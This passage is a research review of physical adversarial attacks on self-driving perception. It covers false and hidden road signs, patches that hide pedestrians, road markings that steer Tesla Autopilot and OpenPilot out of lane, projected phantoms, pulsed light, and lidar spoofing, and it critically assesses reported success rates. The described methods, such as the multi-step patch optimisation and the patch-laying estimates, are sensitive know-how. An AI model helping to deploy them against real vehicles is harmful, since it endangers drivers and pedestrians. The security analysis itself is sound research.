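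DiffSign also tested how well its pictures deceive people. Of 121 participants, 21% thought the pictures showed the real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. But only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so most people would probably find them odd if they looked closely.

The attack transferred well to other detectors in the physical test. Faster R-CNN detected the false stop sign in 100% of frames, DETR in 99%, YOLOv3 in 94%, the newer YOLOv11 in 81% and YOLOv4 in 64%. YOLOv4's detection rate depended strongly on distance, falling from 100% below 10 metres to 17% between 25 and 30 metres.

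Ma and colleagues ran this transfer test on a sunny day with the camera head-on. In their digital simulation, which pasted the pictures onto 1,000 backgrounds at random sizes and rotations, DETR detected the false sign 42% of the time. The physical rate was more than twice as high. Since printing normally weakens an attack, this suggests that the outdoor conditions were easy.

The simulation also shows that the generator helps the attack work across detectors. SIB, a 2019 attack that adjusts pixels directly, succeeded in 98.6% of images on YOLOv3, the detector it was designed for, but in at most 20.4% on any of seven others. DiffSign averaged 82.7% over all eight. In a physical comparison on YOLOv3, SIB worked only within about 15 metres and DiffSign up to 30. At 50 km/h, the extra distance gives a car about one more second to react to the false sign. Ma and colleagues also drove two production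 cars past their pictures, a test that belongs with the others on commercial sign recognition.

### Patterns that hide pedestrians

In 2019, Thys and colleagues showed that a person could evade an object detector by holding a printed board. They targeted surveillance cameras rather than cars. They tried lowering the detector's objectness score, its score for the class "person", and the product of the two. Lowering the highest objectness score worked best, and many later attacks use the same loss.

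Other researchers moved the pattern onto clothing. In 2020, Xu and colleagues made an adversarial T-shirt, and Wu and colleagues made an "invisibility cloak". In 2022, Hu and colleagues made a texture for whole garments. Clothing folds and stretches as people move, so the pattern has to work despite this additional distortion.

In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared these patterns with newer ones, including their own patch, P³A. They argue that the usual scores exaggerate how well such attacks work. A patch may cause the detector to split a pedestrian into several partial boxes, or to report only the upper body. If the true box is 40 × 100 pixels and the reported box covers only the top 45 rows, the IoU is 0.45. At the usual mAP threshold of 0.5, this counts as a missed pedestrian, but a car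 would probably still brake.

Their own measure counts a pedestrian as hidden only if no reported box overlaps the true box at all, and counts an image as a success if at least one pedestrian in it is hidden. The test is strict for each pedestrian but lenient for each image, since hiding one distant pedestrian out of ten is enough.

The comparison also includes T-SEA, which Huang and colleagues designed in 2023 to transfer between detectors, and CAP, which Wei and colleagues designed in 2024 to work with any camera. Cao and colleagues pasted each pattern onto the people in eight image datasets, seven of them from driving. The table shows their results averaged over eight detectors. They used each detector's output on the clean images as the correct answer, so the mAP without a patch would be 100.

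| Pattern | mAP under attack | Images with a hidden pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 83.4 | 19.9% |
| Thys and colleagues, board | 78.2 | 25.5% |
| Wu and colleagues, cloak | 75.4 | 28.5% |
| Hu and colleagues, texture | 72.5 | 31.6% |
| Xu and colleagues, T-shirt | 70.3 | 34.2% |
| Wei and colleagues, CAP | 62.8 | 39.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, T-SEA | 46.4 | 39.3% |
| Cao and colleagues, P³A | 32.5 | 48.9% |

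Random noise hid someone in a fifth of the images, so the figures in the last column greatly overstate the attacks' own effect. Thys and colleagues' pattern hid someone in only 6 percentage points more images than noise did. CAP and T-SEA hid pedestrians about equally often, even though T-SEA looks far stronger by mAP, which supports Cao and colleagues' criticism of that measure.

The comparison is digital, without folded cloth or a second camera, so it does not test what Wei and colleagues designed CAP to do. The physical tests described in this section do not fill this gap because none reports success rates for the same print through several cameras.

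P³A differs from T-SEA in two main ways. For each box, its loss multiplies the objectness score, the "person" score and the overlap (IoU) with the largest pedestrian in the image, who is usually the nearest. It then minimises the highest product among the ten most confident boxes. In a pilot test, lowering the overlap alone reduced the IoU to about 0.6, but the detector still reported the person.

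The training images are small and people take up much of them, whereas pedestrians in driving footage are often tiny. Cao and colleagues therefore also place some of the training images in a larger empty frame, so that each person stays the same size in pixels but takes up less of the picture.

Across the seven driving collections, P³A hid a pedestrian from detectors not used in training in about 55% of images on average, and T-SEA did so in 46%. Against three newer detectors, a P³A patch computed on YOLOv2 reached 42% (RT-DETRv2), 38% (YOLOv8) and 45% (YOLO11). Cao and colleagues report no random-noise control for these three. If noise did as well against them as against the older detectors, it could account for about half of those successes.

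### A pedestrian in front of a slow car

Cao and colleagues also tested a printed patch on a road. They filmed from a car as it drove at about 7 km/h towards a standing pedestrian who faced the camera, starting 20 metres away and continuing until the car reached him. When he held blank paper, the detector detected him with a confidence above 0.9. With the P³A patch, YOLOv4-tiny, a small and fast version of YOLOv4, missed him continuously from less than 4 metres away for the rest of the approach.

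The longest gap in detection was 69 frames, or 2.3 seconds, compared with 0.17 to 0.40 seconds for three earlier patches, including that of Thys and colleagues. Cao and colleagues report one duration per patch and don't say how much it varied between runs, so it's unclear how much of the difference would reappear in a second recording.

The length of the detection gap also depends on the car's speed. At 7 km/h, a car covers about 4.5 metres in 2.3 seconds. If the patch works over the same stretch of road at 50 km/h, the gap lasts about a third of a second, or ten frames. The tracker in the earlier example, which drops an object after 30 missed frames, would lose the pedestrian only at the lower speed.

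Cao and colleagues concentrate on close range because they consider successful attacks at longer distances unlikely to cause significant safety risks. In normal traffic, however, attacks at longer distances seem more dangerous. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from 50 km/h takes about 14 metres, so a car at that speed that has not started to brake 4 metres from a pedestrian will hit him whatever the detector reports next. To cause that collision, a hiding attack has to work from farther away. A missed detection at 4 metres matters more when the car is crawling or pulling away, although a short-range sensor might still stop it.

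### Patterns on vehicles

A flat pattern on a vehicle is visible only from some directions. Painting or wrapping the whole body can keep part of the pattern in view from every side, but curved panels distort it differently from each position. The method Athalye and colleagues used for their turtle suits this problem because it optimises a texture over many renderings of a solid object. Dual Attention Suppression, which draws a model's explanation map away from the vehicle, is also a body camouflage.

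Zhu and colleagues' attack, AdvAD, trains a single flat pattern against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight of each model during training so that neither dominates. Most of the evidence comes from stored images. On COCO, SSD, which was not used to train the pattern, had an mAP of 56.89 with a plain grey patch and 32.08 with AdvAD, compared with 37.47 for Thys and colleagues' method and 40.06 for T-SEA.

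That ranking contradicts Cao and colleagues' comparison, where T-SEA lowered mAP much more than Thys and colleagues' pattern did. Zhu and colleagues computed both patterns on YOLOv5, applied them to every class of object and used different images. A ranking of patches therefore holds only for the conditions under which it was tested.

Zhu and colleagues also trained on other pairs from the same three detectors, which makes it possible to see how each does as the unseen one:

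| Unseen detector | mAP with grey patch | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 58.89 | 28.15 |
| SSD | 56.89 | 32.08 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.95 | 33.87 |

The attack transferred in all three cases, but least effectively to the two-stage detector. The adjustable weights seem to have contributed little, since removing them raised mAP by at most 0.4 points, and by 0.1 on the unseen SSD.

They then rendered the pattern on trucks in the driving simulator CARLA and ran detectors on images from several viewpoints. The simulated car did not act on the detectors' output. Zhu and colleagues report misplaced boxes and false detections, but by Cao and colleagues' reasoning, a misplaced box that still overlaps the truck would not stop a car from braking for it.

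The physical evidence consists of pictures of vehicles and people with and without the printed pattern. Zhu and colleagues write that success rates were high but give no rate, distance, angle or speed. The pictures show that the pattern can work after printing, but not how often.

### What short tests in good light can show

The table brings the physical tests together. A dash means that the authors give no figure.

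| Test | Model | Distance | Angle | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, printed objects | Classifier | – | Many | Still | 59% and 82% of photographs took the chosen class |
| Eykholt and colleagues, stop-sign stickers | Two classifiers | 1.5–12 m | 0–60° | Still | 67–100% of 15 photographs took the chosen class |
| Eykholt and colleagues, drive-by with stickers | Two classifiers | From 76 m | Straight approach | 0–32 km/h | 85% and 88% of sampled frames took the chosen class |
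| Ma and colleagues, false stop sign | YOLOv5 | 0–30 m | Several | – | 48–85% of frames contained the false sign |
| Ma and colleagues, false speed limit | YOLOv5 | 0–30 m | Several | – | 97–99% of frames contained the false sign |
| Ma and colleagues, transfer of the stop sign | Six other detectors | 0–30 m | 0° | – | 64–100% of frames contained the false sign |
| Cao and colleagues, pedestrian | YOLOv4-tiny | 20–0 m | Facing the camera | About 7 km/h | Longest gap in detection 2.3 seconds |
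| Zhu and colleagues, vehicles and people | – | – | Various | – | Pictures only |

The percentages can't be ranked, even where the distances are similar, because the tasks and the calculations differ. A classifier given a cropped sign has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a detector can also detect nothing. Eykholt and colleagues exclude images that the classifier misclassified before the attack, whereas Ma and colleagues divide by all frames.

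The effect of a given success rate also depends on the attack's goal. If an attack hides a pedestrian in 48% of frames, the car still has many chances to detect the pedestrian. Making a false stop sign appear in 48% of frames could be enough for an attack to succeed, because a car may respond to the sign after a few frames. The night-time stop sign result is therefore more worrying than a comparison with the daytime figures suggests.

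Hundreds of frames from one approach are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials, because they share the same site, light, camera and print. If each approach counts as one trial and all n independent trials succeed, the true success rate is above 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. One success in one trial gives a lower limit of 5%, and ten in ten give 74%. These limits apply only to conditions like those of the test.

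Those conditions were mostly mild. Only Ma and colleagues report separate success rates for different lighting, and the rate for their stop sign fell by almost half between sun and night. None of the tests gives a success rate for rain or fog. The highest recorded speed is 32 km/h. Ma and colleagues imagine a false 5 km/h limit causing a rear-end collision on a motorway, where cars travel much faster. At 100 km/h, a car crosses their 30-metre test range in 1.1 seconds. Whether it would brake hard for a sign it detects so briefly depends on its tracker and planner, which the recordings did not test.

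## Attacks on lane detection

Lane lines affect the car more directly than speed limits do. In a typical assisted-driving system, the car steers towards the middle of whatever lane the camera model detects and updates its steering many times a second, whereas a false speed limit has to get past a tracker and a planner before it changes the car's speed.

### From lane lines to the steering wheel

Some lane detectors mark the pixels in each lane line, some directly output the coefficients of a curve, and others go through the image row by row, choosing the column where each line crosses that row. Models that output pixels or points need an extra step to fit a smooth curve through them, so false points on one stretch of road can also bend the curve elsewhere.

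Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, describe how automated lane centring, a Level 2 function, uses these curves. If ξₗ and ξᵣ are the coefficients of the left and right lines, the desired path has the coefficients

ξ = ½(ξₗ + ξᵣ).

If an attack shifts the left line by 2 metres at a point 20 metres ahead and leaves the right line unchanged, the path shifts by 1 metre at that point. A controller calculates the steering angle needed to follow the path, and a limiter restricts how fast the steering wheel can turn.

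The system Sato and colleagues tested limited steering changes to 0.25° every 10 milliseconds, so one fooled camera frame could turn the steering wheel by at most 1.25° before the next frame arrived. At 72 km/h, this moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres, so fooling a single frame has almost no effect on the car's position.

Errors that persist add up quickly, however. Moving 0.3 millimetres sideways in 0.05 seconds takes an acceleration of 2 × 0.0003 / 0.05² = 0.24 m/s². If every frame adds that much, the sideways acceleration grows by 4.8 m/s² each second, and the deviation after t seconds is 4.8t³/6 = 0.8t³ metres:

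| Time under attack | Sideways deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.1 mm |
| 0.25 s | 1.3 cm |
| 0.50 s | 10 cm |
| 0.75 s | 34 cm |
| 1.00 s | 80 cm |

This is a rough upper estimate, since it ignores tyre slip and assumes that the wheel keeps turning at its maximum rate.

Sato and colleagues measure an attack's success by the car's lateral deviation. The car reaches the edge of its lane after moving (L − C)/2 from the centre, where L is the lane width and C is the car's width, including mirrors. For a Toyota RAV4, this distance is 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a narrow local road. Unlike mAP, lateral deviation measures what the car does, but it doesn't show whether there is an empty shoulder or a lorry beyond the line.

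### Stickers at a crossroads

In Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), researchers put stickers on the road and a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the oncoming lane. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* reports that they used three stickers. The researchers had reverse-engineered the software, but the lab states that the lane attack does not require breaking into the target car's computer.

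The lab found that lane recognition worked well in ordinary conditions. According to a passage of its report quoted by the security company Sophos, the weakness was that the car based its steering decisions only on the lanes the camera detected.

Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) describe such an attack more fully in *Too Good to Be Safe*. Several of them worked at Keen Security Lab, and they used the same car model and software version, 2018.6.1. The two publications probably describe overlapping work, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

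Jing and colleagues located the camera image and the detector's output in the memory of their own car's graphics processor. They could then add a simulated sticker to the image and see whether a lane line appeared in the output. They scored each sticker by

S = V(lane) / V(sticker),

where V(lane) is the total brightness of the false line in the output and V(sticker) is the total brightness added to the camera image. A high score means a strong false line from a faint mark. They could not compute gradients, so they used particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate stickers move step by step towards the best ones found so far.

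One of the best digital marks was 1 centimetre wide, 92 centimetres long and brighter than the road by only 12 levels out of 255. The physical test used white stickers, including a single strip 1.5 metres long and 1 centimetre wide. The detector reported a false line as the car approached from 15 metres away to 3 metres, more strongly when the strip ran parallel to the car than when it was turned by 15 or 30 degrees.

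They then drove the car through a crossroads, where the painted lines stop. In auto-steer mode at just over 40 km/h, it followed the false line 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane. Jing and colleagues don't report how many attempts they made, so the success rate is unknown.

They also write that the swerve took 0.918 seconds, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds a driver needs to react to an unexpected event. That time seems to be calculated, since it is exactly how long a car at 40 km/h takes to travel 10.2 metres, twice the sideways distance of 5.1 metres. It is also implausibly short, because a car that starts out driving straight would need a sideways acceleration of at least 2 × 5.1 / 0.918² = 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can usually provide. At 3 m/s², still a sharp swerve, the same movement takes 1.8 seconds.

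In response to the 2019 report, Tesla said the test was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be ready to do so. When Jing and colleagues sent Tesla their findings, the company confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour in auto-steer mode and again stressed that drivers must pay full attention. It mentioned no plan to fix the weakness.

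### A patch that allows for the car's own movement

Small stickers seem to work mainly on roads without real lane lines. Sato and colleagues added straight white lines to roads that already had markings, testing every combination of start and end points at 20-centimetre intervals. Within an area 12 metres long, the most effective line made the car leave its lane in only 2.5% of scenarios.

One attack uses a grey road patch with a pattern resembling dirt. The patch reproduces any real lane lines it covers, and the dirt pattern must be darker than those lines. The patch is 5.4 metres wide and up to 36 metres long. The attack targeted OpenPilot, an open-source Level 2 system that owners can add to more than 80 car models by mounting a dashcam.

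The attacker faces a difficulty that does not arise with a stop sign. If the patch makes the car steer left, the next frame shows the road from further left, and the pattern has to work from there too. Averaging over random views does not capture this, because each view depends on how the car responded to the previous one. Sato and colleagues therefore simulate the drive while they compute the patch:

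1. Take a frame recorded on the target road, convert it to a view from above and insert the patch.
2. Shift and rotate the view to match the position the attacked car would have reached by then.
3. Convert it back to the camera's perspective and run OpenPilot on it to get a steering angle.
4. Use a simple model of the car's motion to calculate its next position, and repeat from step 1 with the next frame.
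5. After the last frame, calculate how each part of the patch should change, average over all frames, update the patch and start again.

The update in step 5 needs a gradient, but OpenPilot's steering calculation does not provide one. Sato and colleagues instead use the slope of the desired path. If ρₜ(d) is the path's sideways position at distance d in frame t, an attacker steers the car left by maximising the sum of the slopes ρₜ′(d) over all distances and frames, with a penalty for visible dirt. This bends the path, and the controller steers along it.

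They tested the attack on 40 ten-second clips of real driving, half from highways and half from local roads. In each clip they tried to steer the car once to the left and once to the right, giving 80 scenarios. The car left its lane within 2.5 seconds in 97.5% to 100% of them, depending on how faint the dirt had to be, and took about 0.9 seconds on average. With a 36-metre patch, the full method succeeded in 100% of scenarios, compared with 50% for a patch optimised over random views of a single frame. At 12 metres, the rates were 66% and 0%.

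This is a white-box attack on one system. Patches computed for one of three OpenPilot versions worked on the other two in 63% of cases on average. The attacker also has to lay the patch on a public road. Sato and colleagues estimate that two people could lay one of its 15 pieces in 5 to 10 seconds, and that the attack would still succeed in 93.8% of scenarios with eight pieces.

### From recorded clips to a real car

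The first test used digitally altered video and a calculated path. Three further tests covered other steps of the attack:

| Test | Patch | What moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded clips | Digital, up to 36 m long | A calculated path | 97.5–100% left the lane |
| Scale model, 1:12 | Printed, equivalent to 12 m | Nothing | Steering command of 20–26° to the left |
| Driving simulator | Digital, 70 m long | A simulated car | Hit a barrier or truck in all 360 runs |
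| Toyota Camry | None; false lane output fed in | A real car at 45 km/h | Hit cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs |

The scale model showed that the pattern can still work after it is printed. For one frame, Sato and colleagues had predicted a steering command of 23.4° to the left, and with the real dashcam the command was 24.5°. Without the patch, the command was 0.9° to the right. The patch kept the command at 20° or more in 12 lighting conditions, but the brightest, at 1,210 lux, was only equivalent to an overcast day, and bright sunlight is about 100 times stronger.

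In the Camry, they injected the false lane data directly into OpenPilot to see whether the car's other safety functions would prevent a crash. Lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same lane detector. Forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never engaged. In ten runs without the attack, the car did not touch the cardboard boxes. But cardboard reflects radar weakly, so a system that uses radar might have braked for a real vehicle.

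Sato and colleagues did not drive a car over a full-size printed patch. They explain that they had no private test track and that OpenPilot would not engage on their car below 45 km/h. Each step of the attack worked in at least one test, but the patch length varied between tests, so the 100% collision rates do not apply to a printed patch on a real road.

According to UC Irvine, the team informed 13 companies that develop lane-centring systems. Ten replied and said that they had started investigations.

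### Whether the driver can react in time

Tesla's reply assumes that the driver can correct the error. Sato and colleagues allow the driver 2.5 seconds to react, based on a California handbook for commercial drivers that gives 1.75 seconds for perceiving a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds for acting on it. Jing and colleagues cite reaction times about half as long, and the choice of reaction time makes a large difference.

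If a car travelling at 72 km/h follows the 0.8t³ estimate for the first 0.89 seconds, it moves 0.56 metres sideways and is then drifting at 1.9 metres per second. If it keeps that heading, it will be about 1.15 metres off course when a driver who needs 1.2 seconds to react starts to correct. On a highway, that is 40 centimetres over the line. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds, the car will be 3.6 metres off course, a full lane width. Neither driver keeps the car in its lane, but the one who reacts sooner may well avoid a collision.

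Smaller patches give the driver more time to react. The car took 1.28 seconds on average to leave the lane with an eight-piece patch and 1.63 seconds with a six-piece patch. An alert driver with the shorter reaction time could start correcting before a six-piece patch pushed the car out of the lane.

Many drivers are not that alert. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study of Tesla Autopilot in which 40% of drivers did not prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system failed. Drivers also may not recognise the patch as a hazard. Of 100 people who saw still images from the driver's seat, fewer than 15% said they would take control 2.5 seconds before the car left the lane, about the same share as for a clean patch. For the dirtiest version, the share was higher but still below 20%.

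### Newer lane models

The software in these tests dates from 2018 and 2019, and it's hard to infer from published accuracy how later models would respond. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, compared four major types of lane detector and found that the standard accuracy scores did not reflect how robust each was when used to steer a car under attack. They also judged drawn lines less effective than the dirty patch but a more severe threat, because the lines are so easy to apply.

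Later work has sought attacks that need less knowledge of the system. *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) uses shadows and assumes no access to the model's internals. Gupta and Passerone (2026) still use the dirty road patch to illustrate lane attacks.

OpenPilot now uses a model called Supercombo, which *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as a single network that detects lane lines and vehicles ahead and also plans the car's controls. The study digitally altered the image of the vehicle ahead. When that vehicle was less than 20 metres away, the strongest attack changed the predicted distance by 34 metres on average, compared with 0.3 metres for random noise. The study did not test attacks on the lane predictions, but these may not be much more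 reliable than the distance predictions. A network that outputs the path directly might even be easier to attack, because the attacker could compute gradients for the path without a substitute for the steering calculation.

### Cars that locate themselves on a map

A car with a detailed map can compare the lane its camera detects with the lane on the map. Sato and colleagues consider this more feasible for Level 2 cars than adding lidar, but they note that such cars generally did not use detailed maps at the time. Tesla had rejected the approach as impossible to scale.

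The dirty road patch should be easy to detect in this way. With a steering ratio of 15 and 2.7 metres between the axles, a steering-wheel angle of 24° takes the car about 2 metres off a straight path over 20 metres. Errors in the car's estimated position would normally be much smaller. A weaker attack that moved the car only 0.285 metres, enough to reach the line on a narrow local road, could be harder to distinguish from ordinary errors in positioning and lane detection. Roadworks cause a different problem because the camera may be right and the map out of date.

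None of the lane attacks described here targeted a car that locates itself on a map, so it is unclear how such a car would resolve the disagreement. The map also helps only if the car knows where it is, and Jing and colleagues cite work in which Shen and colleagues misdirected a vehicle by forging satellite-positioning signals.

Checking the lane lines would not stop every attack that uses the road surface either. Gupta and Passerone describe AdvRoad, a printed poster that blends into the road and causes camera-based 3D detectors to report an object where there is none. A car following its mapped lane perfectly might still brake for the false object.

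## Attacks through light, sound and other sensors

Somebody could find and remove AdvRoad's poster, but a projector can put a false object on the same stretch of road and leave nothing behind. Other attackers aim light, sound or radio waves at the sensor itself. None of these attacks changes the real signs, vehicles or pedestrians.

### False objects made of light

Phantom attacks show a car a picture of an object, which can be projected or printed instead of shown on an electronic display. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes hiding false signs in printed advertisements. A camera-based detector judges objects by their appearance, so a picture of a pedestrian can fool it without the attacker having to compute a perturbation. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which describes projecting false lane lines onto a test track, phantoms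 exploit what a model is meant to do rather than its weaknesses. A more accurate detector might therefore recognise the phantom more reliably.

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues inserted a stop sign into a digital billboard advertisement for a fraction of a second, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. The sign can only have appeared in a few camera frames, so a tracker that is slow to drop an object may still be quick to accept a new one. An earlier version of the paper, from 2020, also describes a car steering into the oncoming lane. These demonstrations show that a moving production car can react to a phantom, but they don't show how often it would.

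Light can also change how a real sign looks. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which Hsiao and colleagues reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign with a mirror, and a classifier then classified it as 80 km/h. They also describe GhostStripe, an attack that exploits the row-by-row capture used by many cameras. An LED flickers too fast for people to notice, but its brightness changes between rows, so stripes appear across the sign in the image.

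### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them into one frame. Short exposures preserve bright areas such as headlights, and long ones preserve shadows. This technique, temporal high dynamic range (HDR), assumes that the lighting doesn't change between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) violate that assumption by aiming a pulsed light at the camera.

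If a camera takes three exposures of 1, 8 and 64 milliseconds, a steady lamp adds light to them in the ratio 1 : 8 : 64. After the software corrects for exposure time, all three show the scene brightened by the same amount. A flash that falls entirely within the longest exposure adds no light to the other two, so the corrected exposures no longer match. Depending on how the camera merges them, the frame may be too dark, too bright or low in contrast. The attacker doesn't need to know the exposure times or synchronise the flash exactly with the camera.

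Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras indoors from 2 metres away. Their controls were a steady light of the same measured brightness and flashes at random frequencies. Compared with the steady light, 50.0% of frames from an iPhone and 33.7% from a Wyze security camera showed "extreme darkening", a drop in brightness of at least 80%. Several other cameras produced brighter images.

This measure exaggerates how much brightness the camera loses. In one comparison for the Wyze camera, brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under the pulses. Even an image as bright as the one with no added light would count as extreme darkening, because 11.2 is 84% below 68.2. With a camera that took only single exposures, 27% of frames also lost at least half their brightness, so merging exposures cannot explain every failure.

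For the vehicle test, Domeke and colleagues placed the light 3 metres in front of a parked car running OpenPilot. The display normally showed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked it, but under the pulses it showed neither. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. A pedestrian became brighter and stood out more from the background, although glare obscured other parts of the image. The researchers did not observe OpenPilot's internal detections, so the test does not show whether OpenPilot missed either object.

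In simulation, the effect weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres. In daylight, brightness changed by less than about 8% even at the closest settings. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, so a roadside light would have little time to act. A light on a vehicle travelling just ahead could act for longer.

### Sound and electromagnetic interference

Sound can blur a camera's images by disrupting its stabiliser. A motion sensor in the stabiliser measures shaking, and small motors move the lens or the image sensor to compensate. Sound near the motion sensor's resonant frequency makes it register movement that isn't happening. The stabiliser corrects for this false movement and blurs the image. The attacker needs a loudspeaker and a target camera with this kind of stabiliser. Simulated drives with blurred images can test how a car responds to the blur, but not how easily sound would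 produce it on a moving car.

Electromagnetic interference acts on a sensor's wiring and circuits. A strong radio transmission can induce a voltage that changes the signal on its way to the processor, which may add stripes or false colours to a camera image. *ATLAS*, a benchmark for lidar attacks (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), cites a 2025 study called PhantomLidar that used interference to inject 16,000 false points into a lidar's output. That number doesn't show how a car would react.

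### Stripes that confuse stereo cameras

Two cameras side by side can estimate distance because a nearby object shifts more between their images than a distant one. The distance is

Z = f · B / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and d is the shift, or disparity, in pixels. With f at 1,000 and the cameras 0.3 metres apart, a disparity of 30 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away.

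To measure the disparity, the software looks for the same detail in both images. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains that repeated patterns make this difficult because, if a pattern repeats every s pixels, shifts of d, d + s and d + 2s all match almost equally well. With stripes 10 pixels apart, the object in the example could match at 20, 30 or 40 pixels, which would put it 15, 10 or 7.5 metres away.

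University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack based on this ambiguity. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. This made the perception system underestimate the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. They tested the attack in simulations and with a real vehicle at a test site, but the university gives no distance, speed or success rate. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same error. A pattern can also make an obstacle seem farther away, which could delay braking.

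Simple repetition does not always make a patch effective. In one test in *DepthVanish*, a repeated patch 7 metres away produced a depth estimate of 7.1 metres. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) lists block repetition as one of three critical features of an effective patch, alongside dense gaps and sharp edges. Its physical test used a ground robot with cameras at the height of an SUV's, which recorded images as the robot drove up to each patch and stopped 2 metres away.

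An attacker can also create a match where there is no object. *DoubleStar* (2021) uses two projectors, one aimed at each camera. The software treats the two bright spots as one object and reports an obstacle nearby. With the cameras in the example, a disparity of 100 pixels between the spots would put the obstacle 3 metres away.

### False and missing lidar points

A lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. An echo that arrives after 100 nanoseconds, for example, comes from a surface 15 metres away. If an attacker fires a laser pulse into the receiver at the right moment, the lidar records a point where there is no surface. Enough of these points can form the shape of a car. In a removal attack, the attacker's pulses disrupt the real echoes from one direction, so the object there disappears from the point cloud.

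*Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) surveys 19 physical attacks on lidar. Most of the newer lidars it compares randomize the timing of their pulses, which makes it harder to place a false point precisely. In *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, Kim and Kaur (2024) consider lidar data less susceptible to adversarial attacks than images, though not immune.

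Attack equipment has improved quickly. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 study that used 140 false lidar points and a 2023 study, PLA-LiDAR, whose equipment could inject 4,200. PLA-LiDAR made two older detectors report false objects in 51% to 98% of cases. In a 2025 study that included tests at several vehicle speeds, Sato and colleagues found that a wall of false points was enough to trigger emergency braking.

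ATLAS applies simulated versions of these attacks to recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset. For the appearing attack, Zhang and colleagues inserted the points of a parked car that the vehicle approached to within 15 to 20 metres. Nine detectors reported the densest of these false cars in 32% to 54% of cases. PTT, one of the nine, reported half the false cars, but its mAP was 74.9 with and without the attack because mAP averages over so many real objects that one false car per scene barely changes it.

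Detectors that combine several lidar scans were more vulnerable to phantom objects than most single-scan detectors but less vulnerable to removal attacks. They missed the target in 50% to 77% of cases when the attack deleted 90% of the points in the target's direction, and in 94% to 100% when it deleted all of them. The latest scan had by far the most influence. For a detector that combines four scans, the miss rate fell from about 90% to 15% after one clean scan, so a removal attack has to work almost continuously.

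Zhang and colleagues suspect that detectors accept phantoms because of a common training method, in which developers paste recorded vehicles into other scenes to provide more examples. This is much like what the attacker does. To investigate, Zhang's team added a memory module to one detector, but they didn't retrain the detector without the pasted vehicles, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

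### Small changes and adversarial shapes

Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested changes computed against particular detectors. They compared two older and two newer models on stored point clouds. Two of the models divide space into vertical columns and two into small boxes called voxels. The table shows the percentage drop in average precision for cars on nuScenes, a public driving dataset:

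| Detector | Division of space | Points added | Points removed | Points shifted | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older) | Columns | 85.4% | 25.9% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| PillarNeSt (newer) | Columns | 32.2% | 24.6% | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| CenterPoint (older) | Voxels | 3.9% | 15.1% | 65.5% | −0.1% |
| FocalFormer3D (newer) | Voxels | 7.8% | 20.6% | 38.9% | 0.3% |

Shifting points does more damage to the voxel models, cutting their average precision by more than 80% for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. This is probably because voxel models depend on fine geometric detail. Columns blur some of that detail, but added points contaminate a whole column. The newer models were not consistently more robust than the older ones.

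The first three attacks need the model's weights. The black-box attack usually lowered average precision by less than 2.6%, so Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the detectors resist black-box attacks. However, they tested only one such attack. The phantoms in ATLAS also require no knowledge of the model, because they imitate a whole car instead of exploiting a subtle flaw in the detector. The digital tests don't show whether a laser could move individual points as precisely as the attack requires.

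An adversarial shape is an object whose surfaces are designed to reflect a lidar's own pulses in a misleading pattern, so the attacker needs no laser. Gupta and Passerone describe 3D-printed polyhedra that detectors classified as vehicles.

The tests differ in how much of a real attack they included. A dash means that there is no figure.

| Test | Equipment | Distance | Vehicle motion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
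| Nassi and colleagues, false sign | Digital billboard | – | Moving | Car stopped; no success rate |
| Domeke and colleagues, pulsed light | Lamp | 3 m | Parked | Cone area darkened in 23% of frames |
| University of Florida, stereo pattern | Projector | – | – | False distance; no success rate |
| Zhang and colleagues, false car | Simulated laser | 15–20 m at closest | Recorded drives | 32–54% with dense phantoms |
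| Zhang and colleagues, missing car | Simulated laser | Various | Recorded drives | 50–77% with 90% of points removed |
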